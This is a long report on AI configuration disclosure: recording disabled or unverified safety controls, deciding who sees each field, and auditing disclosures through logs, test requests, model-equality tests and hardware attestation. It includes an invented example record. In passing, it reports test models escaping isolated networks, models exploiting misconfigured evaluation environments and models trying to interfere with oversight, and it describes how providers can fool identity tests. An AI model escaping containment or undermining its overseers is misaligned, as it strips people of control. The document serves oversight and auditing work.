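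Attackers also make the reliability calculation used in process plants a poor guide for AI. Bypassing a pressure sensor doesn't usually make the pressure rise, so engineers can estimate the risk from how long the bypass lasts. But an attacker who learns that an account has no filter can target it, and could do a lot of damage in an hour.

A pilot often notices a dead instrument, but an AI system's filter or network restriction can stop working without anyone noticing. Proof tests, such as trying to reach the internet from inside a test network, are therefore at least as useful for AI as the list of known exceptions.

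## What a configuration disclosure should contain

An AI company's counterpart to an airline's minimum equipment list would need to record the configuration that each group of users gets and include an entry for each control that is off, weakened or not applied. An airline needs only the entries, but an AI system has no certified design, so an auditor would also need the configuration record as a baseline for the exceptions.

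None of the AI laws specifies which fields a configuration disclosure must contain. The incidents of 2026 and several formats that researchers have designed for related purposes suggest which fields it should include.

### The fields and the reasons for them

The record should start with the exact model version and a hash of its weights. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. The model's name alone would not reveal a switch to another snapshot. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes recording a hash of the model file together with the settings the model runs with. One of these settings is quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and can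 slightly change the model's answers.

The next field records whether the model's safety training is standard, reduced or removed. Fingerprints can show that two versions differ, but they can't show that one refuses fewer requests, as the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's July test did.

The record can hold either the text of the system prompt or a hash of it. Dutta and Moharir (2026) chose hashes for *AgentRiskBOM*, a record format for AI agents, because they thought a form that demanded companies' full prompts would fail in practice. An auditor who has read a prompt once can use the hash to confirm later that it hasn't changed. However, a changed hash doesn't show whether someone corrected a comma or deleted a safety rule, so the record should also flag edits to safety instructions. If the product inserts the date or the user's name into the prompt, the company should hash the template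 without them.

For each classifier, the record needs to include its version, the subjects and languages it covers, the inputs it reads, and the threshold score at which it blocks a request. A classifier that reads typed messages but not attached files, for example, would miss a harmful request hidden in a file. The record should also include the share of a standard set of harmful requests that the classifier blocks and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake, because the threshold alone doesn't show how well the classifier works. If a new version gives harmful requests slightly lower scores and the threshold stays at 0.70, more of them will get through.

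The fallback rules should specify the substitute model and its version, because that is the model a person is using when their request is flagged. They should also specify whether users get a notice and how long the substitution lasts.

For tools and permissions, a disclosure should above all show what the system can do without a person's approval. Dutta and Moharir's format covers each tool, the accounts and data the agent can reach, the actions that need approval, and whether there is an emergency stop. Network access should have its own line, with the date someone last tested the restrictions by trying to get out, because it was the weak point in the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

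The monitoring field should cover what the monitor reads, how long the company keeps the data, who reads the alerts and what they can do about them. An entry reading "alerts reviewed" would have been accurate for OpenAI in June, so it would be better to name a role with the authority to stop a job and a time limit for deciding. The field should also specify which data the company keeps, because some data can be kept even under a "zero retention" agreement. Anthropic, for example, still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, and it can store prompts and answers when it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

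The company should define user groups by their configuration, so that two employees of the same customer belong to different groups if their filters differ. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets approved organisations use some models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* page, businesses using Cursor, a coding tool, configure this access separately for each group of staff. Anthropic's list of approved organisations could therefore be correct without showing which employees have the safeguards off.

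For each test result, the disclosure should give the configuration used and how it differs from the one each group uses now. It should also include a change log with the time of every change, the old and new values, and the person responsible, so that an investigator can reconstruct an earlier configuration.

The log should cover rules as well as software. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form listed zero-retention customers as "not currently eligible" for the verification programme. A later Anthropic help page allows customers exempt from the company's retention rule to use the programme with zero retention for internal work. Without dates, an auditor could not tell which rule applied at the time of an incident.

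Finally, a named person with authority over research, product and sales should sign the record, because each of these departments can disable a control without telling the others. The signatory should certify only that the company carried out the listed checks and that he or she knows of no other disabled control, because nobody could honestly promise that there are no unknown failures.

### On, disabled and not verified

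The disclosure should give each control a status for each group. "On" should mean that someone tested the running control on a stated date and it worked. "Disabled" should refer the reader to an entry with the details. "Not verified" should mean that the company believes the control is on but has no recent test to prove it. Under these rules, the isolation of Anthropic's test network would have been listed as "not verified".

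A company with no disabled controls should say so explicitly and give the dates and baselines it used. If it leaves the space blank, readers cannot tell whether the company found nothing or never looked. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes a similar problem with the documents companies publish about their models. These documents vary so much in what they cover that readers struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

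*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes a prototype that checks agents made by office workers without programming skills and separates confirmed findings from unknowns. If a setting is private, the prototype marks it "not externally verifiable" and lists the evidence needed to confirm it. The prototype gave the expected result in all six test scenarios, but Levy and Berger had written both the scenarios and the expected results.

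A company could misuse "not verified" to put off a test it expects to fail. Each item marked this way should therefore have a deadline for verification, and the company should publish how many items are overdue.

### The entry for a disabled control

A full entry lists the control, its normal state as a baseline, its actual state, the users affected and their share of traffic. That share can mislead if the company calculates it from the wrong total. For example, a security firm might send 1% of all requests but 20% of those about hacking.

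The entry also needs a reason, an approver, and start and expiry dates. If a control failed unnoticed, nobody will have approved it and the start date may be uncertain. The company should then give the last date it knows the control worked and the date it discovered the failure. Auditors can't assume the control was working during any test or incident between those dates.

The compensating measure should address the same danger as the missing control. Anthropic requires organisations in the Cyber Verification Program to let it keep their data, so that it can look for misuse while the safeguards are relaxed. But a customer exempt from the retention rule can have both relaxed safeguards and zero retention. Anthropic presumably relies on vetting these customers and on whatever it can check in real time. An auditor reading two separate entries might not notice that one removes the compensating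 measure for the other, so each entry should list any other controls disabled for the same users.

The last two parts are the evidence, such as exported account settings, and the test results that no longer apply. To list those results, the approver has to find out which of the company's safety claims depend on the control. Doing this is probably most useful before the approval, when the approver can still refuse.

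### A completed record

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant called Tern, and the developer's head of safety signs the following record on March 5, 2027. The product and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Consumers | Bank with zero retention | Trusted security partner | Internal staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 90% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| Model and fingerprint | 4.2 (a91f…) | 4.2 (a91f…) | 4.2 (a91f…) | 4.3, unreleased (77c0…) |
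| Safety training | Standard | Standard | Standard | Standard, but tests unfinished |
| System prompt | Developer's version 31 | Bank's own; developer has only a hash | Version 31 plus security instructions | Draft of version 32 |
| Cybersecurity classifier | On; blocks at 0.70 | On; blocks at 0.70 | Disabled | Disabled: weakened to 0.90 |
| Fallback after a block | Version 3.9 answers, with a notice | None; request refused | Not applicable | None; request refused |
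| Tools and network | Edits files with the user's approval; internet blocked, tested March 2 | Edits the bank's code with approval; internet blocked, tested March 2 | Runs attack tools in an isolated network, tested March 2 | Runs programs without approval; internet block not verified |
| Monitoring across requests | On, tested March 3 | Disabled | On, tested March 3 | On, tested March 3 |
| Data kept | Prompts and answers, 30 days | Classifier results only | Prompts and answers, 30 days | Prompts and answers, 90 days |
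| Who reads alerts | Safety team, day and night | Safety team, for single requests only | Safety team and a contact at the partner | Security staff, who can stop a job |
| Configuration tested | As running | As running, except for the prompt | Without the partner's tools | Version 4.2 only |
| Latest change | Feb 20: new prompt | Dec 1: zero retention began | Jan 11: classifier off | March 1: threshold raised |
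| Disabled controls | None, compared with all three baselines | One | One | One, plus one control not verified |

The three disabled controls each have an entry.

| Part of the entry | Bank | Security partner | Internal staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Monitoring across requests | Cybersecurity classifier | Cybersecurity classifier |
| Normal state | On, as for consumers | Blocks at 0.70, as for consumers | Blocks at 0.70, under company policy |
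| Actual state | Off (waived) | Off (waived) | Blocks at 0.90 (weakened) |
| Users and traffic | 4,000 people; 6% of requests | 85 people; 1% of requests, but 22% of those about hacking | 600 people; 3% of requests |
| Reason | Bank's confidentiality rules | Classifier blocked authorised security tests | Too many false alarms |
| Approver | Head of safeguards | Head of safeguards | Head of engineering |
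| Start and expiry | Dec 1 to May 31 | Jan 11 to April 11 | March 1 to March 31 |
| Compensating measure | Lower limit on requests per account | Daily human review of flagged sessions | Weekly review of a sample of transcripts |
| Evidence | Account settings; check of stored data on March 3 | Account settings; logs without classifier results | Settings file; 200 test prompts run on March 2 |
| Test results that no longer apply | Detection of attacks split across many requests | Share of hacking requests blocked | Share of hacking requests blocked |

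An auditor would probably start with the internal staff. They send only 3% of requests, but they use a model whose tests are unfinished, with a weakened classifier and an internet block that nobody has recently checked. The head of engineering approved the weaker classifier after engineers complained, so the approval may not have been independent. A weekly review of transcripts would also be too slow to stop an attack that takes an hour.

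The internal column made the record more useful, because a record limited to paying customers would not show whether internal safeguards were deployed. Gioino reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, another AI research fellow, said that on many occasions "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Suppose the developer advertises Tern as "protected by industry-leading safeguards". The phrase may be accurate for all four groups, since it is hard to think of a fact that would make it false. The bank's security manager might take it to mean that the developer looks for attacks spread over many requests, but the record shows that it doesn't do this for the bank. The manager would also learn that the exemption ends on May 31, and could ask what happens then. To judge whether Tern's safeguards lead the industry, a buyer would also need similar records from other developers.

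More careful public statements can also leave out what a customer or auditor needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors its frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing for a stock market listing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment either. These statements are more informative than an advertisement because they disclose gaps. The proposed record would also specify the group of users, share of traffic and date for each gap.

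### What existing formats leave out

System cards cover some of these fields, but companies decide how much to include. NTIA found large differences even between documents from one company. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model listed the share of training data from each source, but its Llama 2 card mentioned only "a new mix" of public data. Google had published a card for its PaLM 2 model but none for Bard, the chatbot built on it.

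An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components, based on the lists that software companies keep of the code they use. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes fields for the model's purpose, release date, licences and hardware, and for tools that monitor its performance. But naming a monitoring tool doesn't show whether it is on, or for whom.

Dutta and Moharir compared several such formats on 16 capabilities. A software bill of materials scored 1, an AI bill of materials 1.5 and a similar format for machine learning 2, while their own format scored 14. Their format's high score isn't surprising, since they chose the capabilities. Still, the older formats scored zero on prompts, tool permissions, human approval and logging, all of which matter to someone auditing disabled controls.

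The audit trails that Ojewale and colleagues propose come closest to a full configuration disclosure. They include entries called risk waivers for temporary or limited-scope departures from standard controls. Each waiver lists who made the decision, the reason, any conditions and links to supporting documents.

An audit trail lists events, so it has no entry for a control that nobody ever installed. An auditor also has to work through the trail to find out what is running today. The trail is probably best used as the source from which software generates a record of the current configuration.

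| Format | Usually covers | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Safety training, main safeguards and tests at release | Fingerprint, thresholds, exemptions for particular customers, later changes |
| AI bill of materials | Model identity, data, licences and software | Prompts, classifiers, fallback, permissions, user groups, disabled controls |
| Agent bill of materials (Dutta and Moharir) | Prompt hashes, tools, permissions, approvals and logging | Classifier thresholds, fallback, user groups, expiry dates, configuration tested |
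| Audit trail (Ojewale and colleagues) | Changes, approvals and waivers | Current state at a glance, controls never installed, "not verified" marks, tests that no longer apply |

### Who should see which fields

A company can keep one full record and show different parts of it to different people. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call this "differential disclosure" in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. In their scheme, governments, other developers and independent experts all see information about risks and safeguards, including cases where a company never adopted safety procedures or the procedures didn't work. Only governments see the details of how the company develops and deploys its models.

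Kolt and colleagues propose sharing that information with competitors only if the competitors share theirs. This could spread useful lessons about failed controls, but competitors don't need to know which customers are exempt from a filter. It seems better to divide the fields of a configuration record among four audiences.

| Field | Public | Customers, for their own service | Auditors | Regulators |
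|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and fingerprint | Version | Both | Both | Both |
| Safety training | Summary | Summary | Full details | Summary |
| System prompt | Hash | Hash of the developer's prompt | Full text | Hash; text on request |
| Classifiers | Subjects covered | Coverage and overall error rates | Everything, including thresholds | Coverage and error rates; thresholds on request |
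| Fallback rules | Full | Full | Full, with logs | Full |
| Tools, permissions and network | Summary | Full | Full, with network tests | Summary |
| Monitoring, retention and alerts | Coverage in general terms; retention period | Coverage; who reads their alerts | Full | Full |
| User groups | Types of group and rough share of traffic | Their own group | All groups, with names | All groups; names on request |
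| Configuration tested | Differences from the public product | Differences from their service | Full | Full |
| Change log | Important changes | Changes that affect them | Full | Important changes |
| Signatory | Name | Name | Name | Name |
| Disabled-control entries | Number of each type, and number overdue | Entries that affect them | All | All, without account names |

Regulators would automatically receive every entry about a disabled control, so they wouldn't have to guess what to ask for. They don't need every threshold, and Kolt and colleagues warn that officials may lack the capacity to protect or analyse what they receive. An auditor can inspect the most sensitive fields on the company's premises without taking a copy.

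When a group is small, publishing a range would be better than publishing an exact figure. If a company has only one security partner, for example, publishing the partner's exact share of traffic could reveal who it is or how much it uses the model.

People who use a model through another company's product, such as the bank's employees, are not the developer's customers, so they would see only the public fields. The developer could make any exemption conditional on the company passing on the entries that affect these users.

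### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to publishing a list of disabled controls is that it would guide attackers. Someone who knew that Tern's security partner had no cybersecurity classifier could try to steal one of its 85 accounts. Tern should therefore keep customers' names out of the public version and describe a control's failure only after repairing it. But it doesn't need to hide that exemptions exist. Anthropic openly invites security professionals to apply for its verification programme, and Cursor explains where to find the setting.

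The risk of attack also limits confidential disclosure to some extent, because each copy of the list could be stolen. The thief could be an AI system. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic has warned that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the mechanisms people use to oversee them. A list of unmonitored internal systems would be useful to such a model, so the company should store the list where its AI agents cannot read it. These risks are reasons to restrict copies, but an auditor can still read the full list on site.

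Companies may also object that attackers could use published thresholds to probe the filters, much as Anthropic argued when it hid a safeguard in Fable 5. Knowing a threshold would help an attacker less than it seems, because users normally see only whether the system blocked a request, not the score the filter gave it. An attacker can also succeed without knowing the threshold. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

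Publishing detailed error rates would be more dangerous. An attacker who read that a filter blocked 99% of harmful requests in English but 60% in Welsh would know to use Welsh. Thresholds and detailed error rates should therefore stay out of the public record. Auditors still need them, and the risk of helping attackers is no reason to withhold them from an auditor.

System prompts can be trade secrets, but Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 90% of users wanted more transparency about them. A company could publish a hash of its system prompt, which would let an auditor check the text in private and confirm later that the company was still using it. This would not satisfy the users who wanted more transparency.

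A developer would struggle to argue that its own prompts are too valuable for an auditor to read. According to ITPro, OpenAI is already giving its outside assessors access to source code and model checkpoints, which are presumably worth more. The argument is stronger if the prompt belongs to a customer. Tern's developer doesn't have the text of the bank's prompt and may have no right to demand it. The auditor would have to ask the bank, and if the bank refused, the auditor should record the prompt as "not verified".

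Ojewale and colleagues suggest a partial solution for companies that won't share records with each other. Each company can publish a signed reference to an entry in its records, together with a few harmless details such as version numbers and hashes. An auditor can then check that the companies' records are consistent without either company seeing the other's secrets.

Some deployments are too secret for the auditor to see even a confidential entry, such as a classified military system when the auditor lacks security clearance. The record should still state that the company has withheld a deployment, so that readers know the record is incomplete.

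Software can record most configuration changes, which eases the reporting burden on developers who may edit prompts and filters every day. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) describes a tool that generates AI bills of materials automatically, with plug-ins that companies can write to collect information from their own systems. Ojewale and colleagues' prototype records training and operating events through small additions to existing software.

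Dutta and Moharir tested whether software could also pick out the changes that matter. They described 13 open-source agents in their format and made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as switching off logging or removing a requirement for human approval. Their program found every change and identified its type correctly. But because it compared written descriptions, it would miss a change to the running system that nobody had recorded.

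People would still have to write the reason, approval and compensating measure whenever a control became weaker. A company with 200 exemptions that each expire after 90 days would have to review about 16 a week, which would take one person roughly a working day each week at half an hour per review. A large developer could spare that time. A small company that builds on someone else's model could refer to the developer's record for most fields and write only about the parts it controls.

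The burden of disclosure limits how often a company should publish. A monthly public summary with prompt notice of important changes is probably enough, while auditors could consult the live record. Even in confidential disclosures, an auditor who received every edit might miss the important ones, so the company should list newly disabled controls separately from routine changes.

A long form can make a disclosure look more complete than it is. The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which used an automatic tool to generate 97,940 AI bills of materials for models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. The tool filled in all the required fields for every model, but the fields for the model card, which include limitations and safety risks, were on average only about 20% complete.

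Almost every bill of materials had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Even so, the least complete bill scored 46.6 out of 100, which could look respectable to someone who saw only the score.

Erfan and colleagues studied documents that software had produced from public pages, many presumably written by hobbyists. A company that had to sign its record might take more care. The result is still a reason not to rely too much on automation to reduce the burden, because software can easily fill a field without adding information.

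A configuration record should have no overall score. Its first page should list disabled controls and unverified ones, and each control marked "on" should come with the date and method of its test. Both public and confidential records can give false comfort, but good form design should address that risk, which does not justify withholding the record.

Companies will probably worry most about legal liability. If OpenAI had kept a signed list of the safeguards missing from its July test, California's lawyers would have wanted it. Kolt and colleagues note that a legal duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. A duty to list disabled controls could have the same effect, since companies that test less find fewer failures they would have to report.

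Liability is the concern most likely to limit confidential disclosure, because a company may fear a regulator more than it fears the public. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report. If that protection were too broad, a company could switch off a filter, report it and escape responsibility for the harm that followed. It would be safer to protect only the act of reporting. A company that found and promptly disclosed a failed control would then face no extra penalty for reporting it, but would remain liable for any harm the failure caused.

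## How to check that a disclosure is true

The head of safety who signed Tern's record could have been mistaken or lying. An auditor can check the record in four ways: compare it with the company's files and logs, send requests that a working control should stop, test statistically whether the running model is the declared one, or get a cryptographic proof from the hardware. Each method requires less trust in the company than the one before it, but isn't necessarily more useful. The hardware proof, for example, covers much less of the configuration than the logs do.

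### Comparing the record with files and logs

Suppose the auditor wants to check that Tern's cybersecurity classifier blocks consumers' requests that score 0.70 or higher. The configuration file shows the threshold that engineers set. The change log shows whether it was different last month and who changed it. The production logs, which the software writes as it handles requests, show each request's score and whether it was blocked. If a consumer's request that scored 0.74 went through, the running system doesn't match the file, perhaps because one server never loaded the latest version.

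Auditors can also look for gaps between the sources. If the classifier's version changes in the production logs on a day with no entry in the change log, somebody changed the system without recording it. If a change was approved but no later change appears, the engineers may never have made it. Ojewale and colleagues propose treating prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety rules as versioned assets, with a time and a person attached to every change, which would make such gaps easier to find.

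They also want an append-only store, where software can add entries but nobody can alter old ones. A common way to make tampering visible is to include a hash of each entry in the next one. If someone rewrites an entry from March, its hash no longer matches the copy in the following entry. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the auditor should leave each visit with a copy of the latest one.

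The auditor should choose which logs to examine, because even an honest engineer might leave out a test system he doesn't consider part of the product. The auditor should also check that the logs are complete, for example by comparing the number of logged requests with the number the company billed for. The company doesn't bill for internal use, so the auditor would need records of computing time to check those logs.

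For many settings, the auditor can check every account instead of a sample. If the logs record which classifier handled each request, a short query can list every account that skipped the classifier. The list would include Tern's 85 partner accounts and any unreported ones. But the company's own software wrote the logs, and a field that reads "classifier: on" may only mean that the classifier ran, not that it worked.

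### How many sessions to read

Auditors need to sample sessions when no field in the log identifies the problem and a person or another model has to read them. If a setting affects a share p of sessions, the chance that one random session is unaffected is 1 − p, and the chance that n random sessions are all unaffected is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is affected is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

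Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit in Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If we treat that as a share of sessions, the probability that a randomly chosen session is affected is p = 0.0003.

| Random sessions read | Chance that at least one is affected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 15,350 | 99% |

A reader of 10,000 sessions would see only about three affected ones and would have to recognise at least one. Someone who recognised one in ten affected sessions would need to read about 100,000 sessions for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. With a hidden limit like Fable 5's, a reader might recognise none, however large the sample. A reader who wrongly flagged one ordinary session in 1,000 would also produce about ten false alarms in the 10,000 sessions.

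A clean sample also doesn't rule out affected sessions. If the auditor reads 10,000 sessions without error and finds none affected, the true share of affected sessions is probably below 0.03%. For a service with 10 million sessions a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 affected sessions daily. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating audits as a continuing estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a requirement, which describes this result better than a "pass" does.

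An auditor who knows what triggers the setting can test for it with far fewer sessions. If the limit affects 3% of requests about AI development, as in the earlier example, an auditor who reads only sessions on that subject needs 99 for a 95% chance of including an affected one. If the auditor can write requests that each have a 50% chance of triggering the limit, five requests give a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. Sending the same five to a version without the limit and comparing the answers would make a weakened answer easier to recognise.

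An auditor who knows only that a limit exists and affects 0.03% of traffic still has to read thousands of sessions. Knowing which subjects trigger the limit reduces the work to an afternoon, which is a good reason to disclose triggers to auditors.

### Requests that a working control should stop

An auditor can use test requests to check the record without trusting the logs. To check Tern's classifier, an auditor might send 200 harmful requests and 200 similar but harmless ones from an account in each user group. If the record gives a blocking rate of 95%, the classifier should stop about 190 of the harmful ones. It would be very unlikely to stop only 170 if that rate were accurate. The record lists the classifier as disabled for the partner's group, so the partner's requests should get past it. If they don't, the record is wrong because the classifier is still active for that group.

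The auditor needs to know whether the classifier or the model stopped each request, to avoid crediting the classifier with the model's own refusals. The auditor should also write new requests, because the classifier may have been adjusted until it caught every request in a well-known set.

Auditors can test monitoring in a similar way. They could spread the steps of a simulated attack across several accounts and measure the time until someone with the authority to close the accounts does so. Only one or two people at the company should know about the exercise beforehand. The auditors should include some accounts that the company can't link to them.

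Anthropic adopted a kind of test request after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it says it also follows.

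By default, the environment should have no outside connection except to the model's own API, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model look for ways out beforehand, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the escape attempt, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment.

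A model's failure to escape is useful evidence that the environment is sealed, but not proof. The model may not have tried hard, and it may find a route on a later run, since some evaluations run thousands of times. Anthropic therefore recommends testing this at length before the evaluation starts. The company also built a classifier that monitors its own evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This covers network changes that happen after the initial check.

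When Anthropic searched recent transcripts from its internal evaluations, it found that models had used various misconfigurations in its isolated environments. None led to a break-in elsewhere. In most cases, the company had previously reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, so it could easily have missed rare problems.

One of the August measures was unfinished. Anthropic wrote that it was "building controls" to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations. An auditor should therefore not have recorded these controls as active until there was evidence that Anthropic had finished them. The word "accidentally" suggests that the controls might not stop an employee who did this deliberately.

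According to the post, automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and the environments stayed in use. An auditor who checks only the alerts that staff acted on would miss such cases, so the sample should include some alerts that staff dismissed.

Smaller organisations could automate simple tests. Levy and Berger began with the legal department of an aerospace company, where nobody knew how to tell if an AI agent the staff had built stopped working properly. They propose a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after any relevant change. For example, the software might call each tool the agent uses and check that it returns the expected fields, or confirm that the agent still has an owner.

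Levy and Berger's prototype auditor runs its tests continuously only if someone connects it to a scheduler. It labels private settings "not externally verifiable", and that label also fits parts of the prototype, because it is a custom version of ChatGPT and OpenAI's platform doesn't let them export all of its settings. They published its instructions and test scenarios instead. They acknowledge that an auditor built on a language model can drift or fail in the same ways as the agents it checks, and the prototype has no automatic safeguard against this.

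### Testing whether the served model is the declared one

An API response includes the name of a model, but the provider's software writes that name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a way to check that name from the answers alone. The method collects many answers from the API and many from the declared model, then tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Comparing one answer from each would be useless, because a model gives varied answers to the same prompt.

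In one version, the auditor uses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of Wikipedia. The auditor gets about ten answers per prompt from the API and ten from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. For example, two answers that both start with "The bank" match in the first two positions. The test then calculates a distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

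MMD = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose that two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API. If an answer from one also matches an answer from the other in 12 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 6. (These figures are invented.)

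Even if both sets come from the same source, the distance between them will rarely be exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance is suspicious. One way to find out is to mix the two sets, divide them again at random and recalculate the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance at least as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

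Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by storing the weights less precisely or by adding a hidden watermark to the answers. With ten answers per prompt, it detected the alteration 77.4% of the time in the median case. It did much worse when the loss of precision was slight.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would change a model's answers. One of the two, Together AI, passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together. The paper declares this interest and states that Together saw none of the work before publication.

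A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. The provider might have compressed the weights, implemented a setting wrongly or added a system prompt. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between the two sets of answers correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy. An auditor should treat a failure as a reason to ask the provider for its configuration.

A dishonest provider can pass the test in several ways. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When the compressed copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. For smaller models, the test usually did little better even when the compressed copy supplied every answer. A provider could also recognise test questions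 and send only those to the genuine model.

Simpler checks did no better. Asking a model its name is unreliable because a system prompt can tell it to claim to be another model. Benchmarks can miss that a model has been compressed. Cai and colleagues found that compression hardly changed scores, with one large Llama model scoring 78.2% before and 77.8% after on a test of general knowledge. Requiring outputs to match exactly is too strict, because even with randomness turned off, various commercial services never gave exactly the same answers as a local copy of the same model.

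The best software method in the study used log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token and are sensitive to small changes in the weights. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model, and the provider has to release the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI released them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and Anthropic released none.

Honest providers can also fail these tests. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to models without changing the models themselves. Gao and colleagues' test then wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and a later test did so in 53%. The later test, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, ranks each of the API's answers among about 100 from a local copy and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread, as they should be if the models are the same.

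Wang and colleagues avoid most of these errors by ignoring the text and looking at which tools a model picks. They offer it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars for scheduling a meeting, and repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations. Models have stable preferences that a system prompt rarely changes. The test had a false-alarm rate of 7% when prompts were added, and it distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs tested.

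In a configuration audit, though, the auditor wants to find unexpected system prompts. An endpoint that passes the tool test and fails the text test is probably running the declared model with undeclared instructions or settings. Wang and colleagues found signs of this on commercial endpoints, where token counts suggested that the provider had added a prompt. If the record includes the system prompt, the auditor can give the trusted copy the same prompt and repeat the text test. The provider would find another failure harder to explain.

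The largest problems have turned up among resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues warn that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that an endpoint that passes once may later serve a different model.

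Reported results are better for newer tests. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, detected all 155 substitutions it tried and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With only 16 comparisons, though, a test with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the mixing trick by looking for a few very odd answers among mostly normal ones, which is the pattern that occasional substitution produces. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers slightly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to the substitute.

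All these methods need a trusted reference, which limits their use for checking the companies that disclosure mainly concerns. Anyone can download Llama, but the reference for Claude or GPT is normally the developer's own API. Outsiders can therefore detect a false disclosure by a reseller, but not by Anthropic or OpenAI. An auditor inside the company could solve this by running the declared snapshot on a separate machine. Even then, the test would cover only the accounts the auditor used and would reveal little about filters that block requests before they reach the model.

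An outsider without a reference can still look for configuration drift by comparing an API's current answers with its past ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can shift which one it gives. Repeating only those prompts costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that needs only the API's text, so a customer could do it continuously. Some of the changes detected will be innocent, because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, a provider's ordinary operations can change what an endpoint serves even when the provider believes the model has stayed the same.

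### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof, rooted in hardware, that a particular program is running on a particular machine. It depends on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for running safety tests in enclaves when the developer won't share its model's weights and the auditor won't share its test questions.

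1. The enclave starts from a published software image. The hardware measures the firmware and the image by calculating hashes of them.
2. The enclave creates an encryption key. The hardware signs the measurements and the public half of that key, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer checks the signature against the hardware maker's public key and compares the measurements with those of the image it has reviewed. If they match, it encrypts the model's weights so that only the enclave can open them. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
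4. The enclave hashes the model and the tests, runs the tests and produces one overall result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links the model's hash, the tests' hash and the result. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log and shuts down if it doesn't. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

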